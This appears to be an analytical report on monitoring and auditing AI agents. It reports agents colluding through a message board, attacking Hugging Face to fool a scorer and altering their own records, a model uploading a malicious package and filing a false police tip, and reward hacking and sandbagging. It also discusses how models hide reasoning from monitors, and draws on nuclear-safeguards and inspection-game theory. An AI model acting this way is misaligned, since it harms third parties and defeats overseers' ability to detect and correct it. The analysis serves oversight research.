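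Outside investigators had mixed experiences with AI readings of the logs. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Fortune (2026) that the AI analysis was "often missing key details, wrong" or hard to understand. Fortune took this as a sign that reasoning monitors may not be a very effective defence. These flaws are a serious problem for anyone reconstructing an incident. Raising an alarm is easier, because the monitor only has to detect that something is wrong, and a person can work out the details.

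### Less of the reasoning is in writing

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. But OpenAI also found Astra substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues had called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist was one of the co-authors of the 2025 paper.

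A trace can lose its value if a model becomes able to do more work without writing anything down, or becomes better at controlling what it writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found signs of both in models it tested before release.

AISI tested unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems and estimated how long each would take a strong competition student. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this unprompted. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence &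 Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines where the two abilities come from. It links unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction, after the first stage of training. Some changes to model architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can make a model better at controlling its trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

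The result on models' control of their reasoning traces differs from OpenAI's March 2026 finding that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more post-training. Both findings may be right, since companies train models differently, but an overseer can't assume that further training will keep traces reliable.

The link with perplexity is more worrying, because better prediction is one of developers' main goals. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that improvements in perplexity consistently increase what models can do without written reasoning. If so, a company could avoid every training method known to damage reasoning traces and still find them somewhat less useful for monitoring as its models improved. Developers can at least choose their models' architecture. Redwood Research (2026) warns that designs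 which let a model carry its thinking forward without words could make monitoring much harder very quickly. It wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their designs allow this.

Reasoning monitors will probably become less effective first on short harmful acts, such as planting a subtle flaw in a file of code, because these need much less thought than a long plan. Action-only monitors are weak there too. Forty minutes of competition mathematics is far less than the days of work that went into the July break-in, and a model that needs written notes for a long plan still has to leave something to read.

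Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning trace is informative about its final output. The method made all three models it was tried on easier to monitor. Their traces had become less useful, in one case because of training against a monitor. The method needs neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad, so it doesn't directly train the model to fool a particular reviewer. But the three models were test cases with known faults, and these results don't show that the method would get a much more capable model to write out reasoning it has no need to write.

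Monitoring actions alone is not a safe fallback either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) accompanies tests in which a monitor that saw only actions missed more misconduct by recent models than by earlier ones. The models were acting on instructions, and the one with the highest miss rate had its safeguards switched off, so the tests measure what models can do more than what they tend to do. They also do not compare, on the same misconduct, monitors that see only actions with monitors that read the reasoning. Reading the reasoning may therefore be becoming less effective while keeping much of its lead over reading actions alone.

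## Auditing agents after the event in the Hugging Face investigation

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many of these had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. On 11 July about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. No monitor was reading their sessions at the time, so investigators had to reconstruct the events from the traces the agents left.

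Review after the event comes too late to block anything, but it has some advantages over live monitoring. No agent is waiting for an answer, so a reviewer can spend days on a question that auto mode has to handle in a moment. The reviewer also knows that something went wrong and roughly when, and can use an agent's later steps to make sense of its earlier ones. In this case the investigators could also read the agents' reasoning, so this should have been one of the easier cases for auditing AI systems from their records.

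### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what its authors learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

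OpenAI chose the period the investigators would study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid anything, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's planned fixes. They also left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The findings therefore help explain how the agents behaved in that period, but give little evidence of how well OpenAI was overseeing them.

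The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI supplied the data they asked for and let them talk with nine of its researchers. They also couldn't question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about future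 invitations.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the team back twice, each time letting the team's AI tools read faster.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Token limit per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million |

The third and last visit changed the findings substantially. OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favoured agents that took part in the attack and left out those that used the message board for something else. For the last visit, it searched for the message board itself. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a recurring term in the messages, was a stage of a large project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had been assigning work to hundreds of others.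 If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the published account could have been wrong about who was organising the agents.

To check whether their collection was still missing anything, the investigators used a copy of the message board, which OpenAI had also given them and which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points. The check also can't find agents that communicated only through other channels, although the investigators' searches suggested that those channels carried a small minority of the traffic.

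### AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, the whole set would hold 6.5 billion tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years of full-time work to read it once. AI agents could read it in under three hours at the first token limit and in about 16 minutes at the last. The higher limit mattered because the investigators had many questions, and a new question often meant reading everything again.

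The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, which is cheap for a serious incident but far too expensive for routine review. At that price, auditing ten million sessions would cost $3 billion, though ordinary sessions are presumably much shorter.

The readers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, and each copy often managed a tree of others. They searched for patterns and chose a small number of excerpts for the investigators to inspect. They also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check this work against the transcripts, but an excerpt usually made little sense without a lot of surrounding material, so they had to take much of the work on trust.

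Some of the AI analysts' work was wrong. One left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect there are other errors they never caught. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but no human could have done the work in the time available.

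A more worrying fault was that the AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request in a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the other agents on the message board.

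Anthropic has run into the same weakness. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public store that supplies most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it. The model's reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later took the three incidents it had studied in depth and tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was being done. Auto mode's monitor, which never sees the reasoning, would also have blocked two of the three. Three cases are too few to establish which kind of monitor is better, but they show that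 reasoning that looks sincere can mislead a reviewer even about a real break-in.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

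Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment that is possible only after the event. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw so that the internet looked more clearly real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore probably not driving its behaviour. METR could not run this kind of test on the main model in the OpenAI incident because it had no access to that model. Auditors who have only the transcript must largely rely on the agent's own explanation of why it acted, which is much less reliable than the record of what it did.

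### Whether the analysts were honest

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of it, and they had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was forbidden. The investigators then asked other copies to report on what those agents had done, which is close to the standard example of a situation where models might collude.

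Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which an analyst lied, but they can't rule it out and aren't confident that they would have noticed. They add that reading thousands of messages between cooperating agents might have given the analysts the idea of cooperating. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that the team didn't believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this.

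There is some reason to think that any deception by the analysts was limited, because they helped to produce a damning account in which hundreds of agents knowingly joined an attack that was outside their assignment. If the analysts were trying to protect the other agents, they did it poorly. But an analyst could leave out a few of the worst excerpts and nobody would notice, because the transcripts are too long for anyone to read. The charitable summary of the malicious pull request illustrates the problem. The investigators have no evidence that the analyst intended to mislead them, but a dishonest analyst might have written much the same thing.

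A second model from another company would have been a useful check because it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's errors and loyalties. But OpenAI would presumably have had to let a competitor's model read confidential transcripts. Planting fake misconduct in the transcripts, as a company can do to test a live monitor, would expose careless analysts, though an analyst capable enough to make sense of this incident might recognize the fakes.

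### Records that agents can change

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents altered part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI analysts' search missed the agent that started the message board.

Altered records make a monitor's measured catch rate misleading. If a monitor catches 80% of the harmful actions it can see, and an agent removes half of its harmful actions from the record, the monitor catches only 40% of them. Tests on intact records would still give a catch rate of 80%, so the overseer would not know that anything had changed.

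The investigators looked for more ambitious alterations and found none, though they acknowledge that a perfect alteration would leave nothing to find. They argue that going from crude tests to a flawless forgery is a large step, and that an agent that managed it would probably have left some half-successful attempts along the way. I see no obvious flaw in this argument for the period they studied, but it is less reassuring about what came later. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents edited the board, mostly because the agents had little reason to and the attempts the team saw had failed.

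An auditor therefore needs at least one record that the reviewed system can't write to, delete or replace. A recorder outside the environment that the agent controls has to log each action as it happens, because an agent may change logs before they are copied somewhere safe at the end of the day. The entries have to go into storage that accepts additions but no edits, and the credentials for that storage have to be kept out of the agent's reach. This last condition is hard to meet when agents are good at breaking into systems and have days to try, as they did in July.

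Separate records also help, because an agent would have to alter all of them consistently. The investigators could compare the message board with the transcripts, and both with Hugging Face's published account of the attack. For instance, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

The investigators also had the agents' reasoning, which the agents showed no interest in altering, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't look there. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their reasoning, so the investigators didn't have to find it from the altered records alone. This was partly luck, since an agent that expected an auditor to read its reasoning might have been more careful. But it is an advantage of keeping reasoning traces even when nobody uses them for live monitoring.

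### How many cases an AI auditor catches

METR's investigators could not measure how much their analysts missed, because nobody knew the right answers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) avoided this problem by using a collection of logs that METR had published from AI agents doing programming and research tasks. Human reviewers had already labelled the logs that contained misconduct. Hall and Thompson gave the logs to five models (GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and compared the models' verdicts with the human ones. Two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. Different instructions might have worked, but Hall and Thompson wanted to stay close to METR's original wording so that they could compare results.

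They looked at reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does worse than it could. In one reward-hacking log, OpenAI's o3 had to write a program to solve a contest problem. It found that it shared some software with the grader and changed the grading function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors caught this.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging result is weaker evidence about real misconduct. Agents had typically sandbagged because someone told them to, and the researchers who built the collection then edited the instruction out of the agents' reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces. The o3 example also suggests that some of the reward hacking was easy to spot, since the agent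 explained in its reasoning exactly what the change would do.

These are still good catch rates, but the auditors also raise many false alarms. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* estimates that the pilot's result at scale would be 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, or 1.5 to one. An auditor with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 2% miss rate would produce that ratio if about 3.2% of transcripts contained misconduct. The ratio gets much worse as misconduct becomes rarer.

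| Share of transcripts with misconduct | False alarms per real catch |
| --- | --- |
| 3.2% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 51 |
| 0.01% | 510 |

A company could manage the workload in the first row, where its staff would read five flagged transcripts to find two real cases. In the last row they would read more than 500 to find one, and after the first few hundred they would probably approve transcripts without paying attention, as Claude Code's users do with commands. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every case, the more false alarms they got. They conclude that the models they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly all misconduct, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common it is.

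This may seem odd, since the same auditor makes the same mistakes in both jobs. The difference is that an estimate needs only the number of mistakes, and a hunt for individual cases needs to know which verdicts are mistaken. Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, as before, and q for the share of all transcripts that the auditor flags. The flags are made up of real catches and false alarms, so

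q = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f

and solving for the base rate gives

b = (q − f) / (1 − m − f).

Suppose the auditor above reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 800, so that q is 8%. The formula gives 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3.2%, with a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. The overseer therefore learns that roughly 320 transcripts contain misconduct, without a person having to read any of them. About 316 of the 800 flags are real, but someone would have to read all 800 to find out which. Another six or seven cases are among the 9,200 transcripts that the auditor passed.

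An estimate like this is enough for many purposes, such as telling whether a new model cheats more than the last one or whether a change in training helped. It isn't enough when a single missed case could be a disaster.

The method also fails when misconduct is very rare. If only 0.01% of transcripts contain misconduct, the auditor flags about 5.01% of them, nearly all by mistake. If the overseer believes the false-alarm rate is 4.9% when it is really 5%, the formula gives a base rate of 0.12%, twelve times too high. In the earlier example, where misconduct was common, the same error would only move the estimate from 3.2% to 3.3%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 180,000 harmless transcripts that people have checked, and the rate may be different for next month's transcripts.

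The formula also assumes an agreed definition of what to count. When METR's investigators used AI to estimate what share of agents had been interested in tampering with their transcripts, they got at least 20% with a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other kinds of tampering, so more data would not close the gap.

The analysts' shared tendency to side with the agent and excuse bad behaviour calls for similar caution. Random mistakes largely cancel out over a thousand transcripts, but this tendency biases every verdict in the agent's favour. An overseer can correct for it only by measuring it on transcripts where the agents make similar excuses. Hall and Thompson have begun to study the related question of whether a model goes easier on other models from the same company.

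### What it costs to find out late

Anthropic's audits of its own transcripts give a better idea of the delays. Its first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

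Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious. An agent's arguments can't affect a search for web addresses, but they could sway the second stage, which also relies on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. Anthropic has since given METR at least eight weeks to investigate, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is much more freedom than METR had at OpenAI.

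In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several less serious cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of this was what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact on the world.

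The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the page contained no description.

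Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did not harm the case because the website, without any involvement from Anthropic or the model, had marked it as spam and never passed it on to detectives. If it had reached a detective, Anthropic could not have warned the police for the first ten weeks because it didn't know about the tip.

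A monitor could have caught this from the action alone, without reading Claude's reasoning, because a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia. Even a fairly weak monitor would probably have flagged the form if it had checked it before Claude sent it. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had given no instructions about submitting forms. Someone who read the transcript the next morning could have added a sentence about forms, which would have made any later run of the same task safer.

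Anthropic had already begun to check some agent actions before they happened. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier also looks for unexpected internet access, but an agent that has permission to browse the web, as Haiku 4.5 did, wouldn't necessarily set it off. After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It says it will keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. Until then, those evaluations can't show how Claude behaves on the live web.

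## Nuclear safeguards and inspection on a limited budget

AI companies can have a model read nearly every session, though they sometimes don't. Nuclear inspectors have never been able to check that much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that governments don't divert nuclear material from uses such as power and medicine to weapons. Its inspectors can't see what a government intends, so they count and measure uranium and plutonium.

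The IAEA concluded its first safeguards agreement with Canada in 1959, according to the Arms Control Association. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors visited more than 1,380 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's annual report for 2024, so each gets an average of a little over two visits a year.

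The IAEA's safeguards operation is small for the job. Its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39% of the operational budget. Member states held the total flat in cash terms, although the amount of material keeps growing. Dividing the verification budget by 3,000 field visits gives about €57,000 per visit, which also has to cover laboratories, equipment and the staff in Vienna. Roughly 230,000 bombs' worth of material was under safeguards at the end of 2022, so the agency has about €740 a year to monitor each bomb's worth.

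### How the inspectors check

The process starts with a declaration. Each state reports what nuclear material it has, where it is, and every later change. Inspectors then test the report using material balance accounting, which works like a shop's stocktaking:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If inspectors measure 508 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, or it may be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error.

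Whether 2 kg matters depends on the significant quantity, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so accounting alone can't rule out a theft there.

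Seals and cameras help a small number of inspectors account for long periods when none of them is on site. Once inspectors have measured a container they can seal it, and on the next visit they only have to check that the seal is intact. Cameras record what happens between visits in places like reactor halls and storage ponds. Any problem goes unnoticed until someone checks the seal or reviews the footage.

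The agency also makes some visits at random and at short notice. At certain fuel plants, the operator has to enter each day's deliveries in an electronic mailbox and can't edit them afterwards. Inspectors may then visit to compare the entries with the material. The operator has to commit to each entry before knowing whether anyone will check it, so any false entry risks being caught.

Inspectors also have to find a diversion before the state can turn the material into a weapon. The agency's timeliness goal is one month for highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal in July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had interrupted inspections. By September 2026 the agency had done no field verification in Iran for over six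 months, apart from one inspection of the Bushehr power plant in June, according to a speech by its director general reported by Anadolu Ajansı. The IAEA (2026) says that without declarations and access it can't conclude that no diversion has taken place. This is a serious gap, but the agency does know which checks it has missed.

### How many cans to open

Inspectors rarely measure everything in a store. They set a target probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, then measure enough items to reach it. The agency has traditionally used targets of 90%, 50% and 20%, with the highest for material closest to being usable in a weapon.

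Suppose a store holds N cans and a thief has emptied r of them. If inspectors will accept a probability β of missing the theft, the number of cans they need to check is about

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

If the store has 1,000 cans, the answer depends heavily on how much each one holds.

| Chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium | Cans to check if each holds 1 kg | Cans to check if each holds 8 kg |
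| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 28 | 200 |
| 50% | 83 | 500 |
| 90% | 250 | 900 |

If the cans hold 1 kg each, the thief has to empty eight, and inspectors who open any one of those will discover the theft. If the cans hold 8 kg each, the thief needs to empty only one, so the inspectors have to open nearly all of them. A thief could also take 100 g from each of 80 of the 1 kg cans. The inspectors would then need to check only about 29 cans for a 90% chance of picking one with material missing, but their instruments would have to detect the loss of a tenth of a can's contents.

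### When the threat of a check is enough

The IAEA doesn't have to catch every diversion if states think the risk of being caught is high enough. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says the safeguards department's mission is to deter proliferation "through the risk of early detection". The theory of inspection games deals with how high that risk must be. According to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn started this theory in the early 1960s with US-Soviet arms control monitoring in mind.

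In the simplest version, the inspected party either complies, which is worth 0, or violates. An undetected violation brings a gain G, and a detected one brings a penalty P. If q is the probability of detection, a violation is worth

(1 − q)G − qP

on average. This is negative, so that complying is the better choice, when

q > G/(G + P).

If G is 1 and P is 9, the threshold is 1/10, so any detection probability above 10% is enough. The threshold would fall to 1% with a penalty of 99 and rise to 50% with a penalty equal to the gain.

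Deterrence is this cheap only if a penalty always follows detection. The IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports to its member states and the UN Security Council, and they may disagree about what to do. If they act on only half of the detected violations and the violator otherwise keeps the gain, the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. False accusations also raise it, because they make complying less attractive. If a complying state still has a 5% chance of suffering the full penalty, the threshold becomes (G + 0.05P)/(G + P), which is 14.5% in this example. Dishonest inspectors would lower the real value of q without anyone noticing.

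The inspector also has to stick to the plan. Suppose each inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a violation saves 20. If the other side always complied, the inspector would be tempted to stop inspecting to save money, and the other side would then start violating. With a penalty of 9 for being caught, the equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, has the inspector inspecting 10% of the time and the other side violating 5% of the time. Raising the penalty to 99 lets the inspector cut inspections to 1%, but the violation rate stays at 5% because it depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits.

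An inspector can avoid this by committing in advance to an inspection rate slightly above the threshold. The other side then does best by always complying. Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) credits this idea of inspector leadership to Maschler, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir develop it in the survey chapter "Inspection Games" (2002). An overseer should therefore fix the audit rate publicly and make it hard to cut, especially after a long run of clean results, when audits look like a waste of money.

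In Dresher's game, the inspector must spread a few visits over a larger number of periods, while the inspected party can count the visits and violates at most once. In the smallest case, there are two days and one visit, and both sides have equal stakes in whether a violation succeeds. If the inspector visits on the first day, the other side can violate freely on the second. The inspector's best plan is therefore to visit on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait until the second. If both sides play optimally, an undetected violation occurs with probability 4/9 and a detected one with probability 1/9.

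The inspector would do better if the other side couldn't tell whether a visit had taken place. Choosing either day with equal probability would then give the inspector a 50% chance of detecting any violation. If the violator stood to lose as much when caught as it would gain when undetected, it would gain nothing on average. This is a good reason not to tell an untrusted system which of its actions were audited.

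### Fifty small violations and one large one

Early versions of these games assumed that an inspector who is in the right place always catches the violator. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that later work relaxed this assumption. It makes a large difference when audits are scarce. Suppose an overseer audits 5% of items at random, and an audit detects 80% of the violations it examines. The chance of catching any given violation is

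0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, or 4%.

If someone commits fifty separate violations and each has an independent 4% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.96^50 = 0.87, or 87%.

On average, the first violation detected is the 25th, so 24 succeed before it. That may be acceptable if the harm is small and the overseer can repair it. An employee who pads expense claims by €100 at a time would take about €2,400 before being caught, and the employer could then check the old claims and recover the money. The audits also identify a person or fault that needs attention, and dealing with it stops later violations.

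None of this helps with a single irreversible violation, which the overseer has only a 4% chance of catching. That chance could still deter a violator if the penalty were more than 24 times the gain, but a violation on this scale tends not to meet that condition, because the gain may be enormous and a violator who succeeds may be impossible to punish. If the gain is 100 and the penalty is still 9, the detection probability has to exceed 92%.

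Every instance of a rare catastrophic action therefore needs review before it happens. In the example, this would raise the chance of detection from 4% to 80%, at twenty times the cost. Even 80% is low when a miss could be catastrophic. Three reviews that each caught 80% would together catch over 99% if their misses were independent. But reviewers tend to miss the same things, as the testers and auto mode did in Anthropic's August study.

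An overseer who can't review everything can review every instance of the few kinds of action that could be catastrophic and sample the rest. The IAEA does something like this when it sets stricter goals for plutonium than for natural uranium. Auto mode reviews only the riskier kinds of action. The approach works only if the overseer knows in advance which actions are dangerous and sees all of them.

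### Iraq before 1991

The IAEA did not see all of Iraq's nuclear facilities. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors went there about twice a year to check the highly enriched uranium in the reactor fuel, and each time they found all of it.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors returned with much wider powers from the UN Security Council and discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme with thousands of staff. Iraq had built a plant at Tarmiya to enrich uranium using giant electromagnets, had started a second one at Ash Sharqat, and was working on weapon design at Al Atheer. It had declared none of this. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near those the inspectors visited.

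The checks on declared material had worked as designed. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a diversion at the sites they visit and no chance elsewhere, a government that can choose where to work can avoid detection entirely. More inspections at the reactors would not have changed this. The agency had a legal right to request special inspections at other sites, but it had little information on which to base a request and had never used the right at an undeclared site.

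The declared material was also at risk. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make one bomb from the reactor fuel, planning to extract the uranium between inspections. Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and found it all there. Allied bombing stopped the project in January 1991. Iraq was already under sanctions and facing a war, so the further penalty for breaking the treaty was presumably small, and a chance of detection that had been high enough to deter it in peacetime no longer did.

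The main response was the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement whose standard text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can detect microscopic particles of enriched uranium. Analysts in Vienna compare the declarations with trade data, published research and satellite images.

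The protocol also means the agency can draw a broader conclusion. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states, each of which had a protocol in force. In another 92 states without nuclear weapons, it concluded this only for declared material, either because they had no protocol or because it hadn't finished looking for undeclared activity. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with an old type of agreement that suspends most checks.

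This caution is sensible because, according to its statement for 2023, the agency can't give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material unless the protocol applies there. Syria, for example, had no protocol in 2007, when Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that the agency considers very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. The protocol also saves effort, because the agency can inspect a state's declared sites less often once it has drawn the broader conclusion for that state. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse.

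### What carries over to software

Nuclear safeguards are easier because uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make, and because if someone takes 8 kg from a store, the store is 8 kg short. But copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a stocktake won't reveal the theft. The closest equivalent to uranium is probably the specialised chip. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and inspectors could count the chips. But a finished model needs far fewer chips to run, so counting them would be a much better check on who is training powerful systems than on what the systems do afterwards.

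An AI company can also have far more places to inspect than the IAEA. The IAEA covers about 1,380 facilities and locations worldwide, and a new enrichment plant takes years to build. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents running at once in August, and an agent can start another in seconds. AI companies have already had failures like the one in Iraq. OpenAI, for example, wasn't running its monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A company can't learn much about its overall safety from a monitor's miss rate until it has a complete list of where its agents run.

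Software is cheaper to monitor than nuclear material. A field visit works out at about €57,000, so inspectors can only sample most nuclear material. A monitor can read tens of millions of sessions without the agent's permission. An AI company can therefore review every dangerous action in the places it knows about, and use random audits to find out what the monitor misses.

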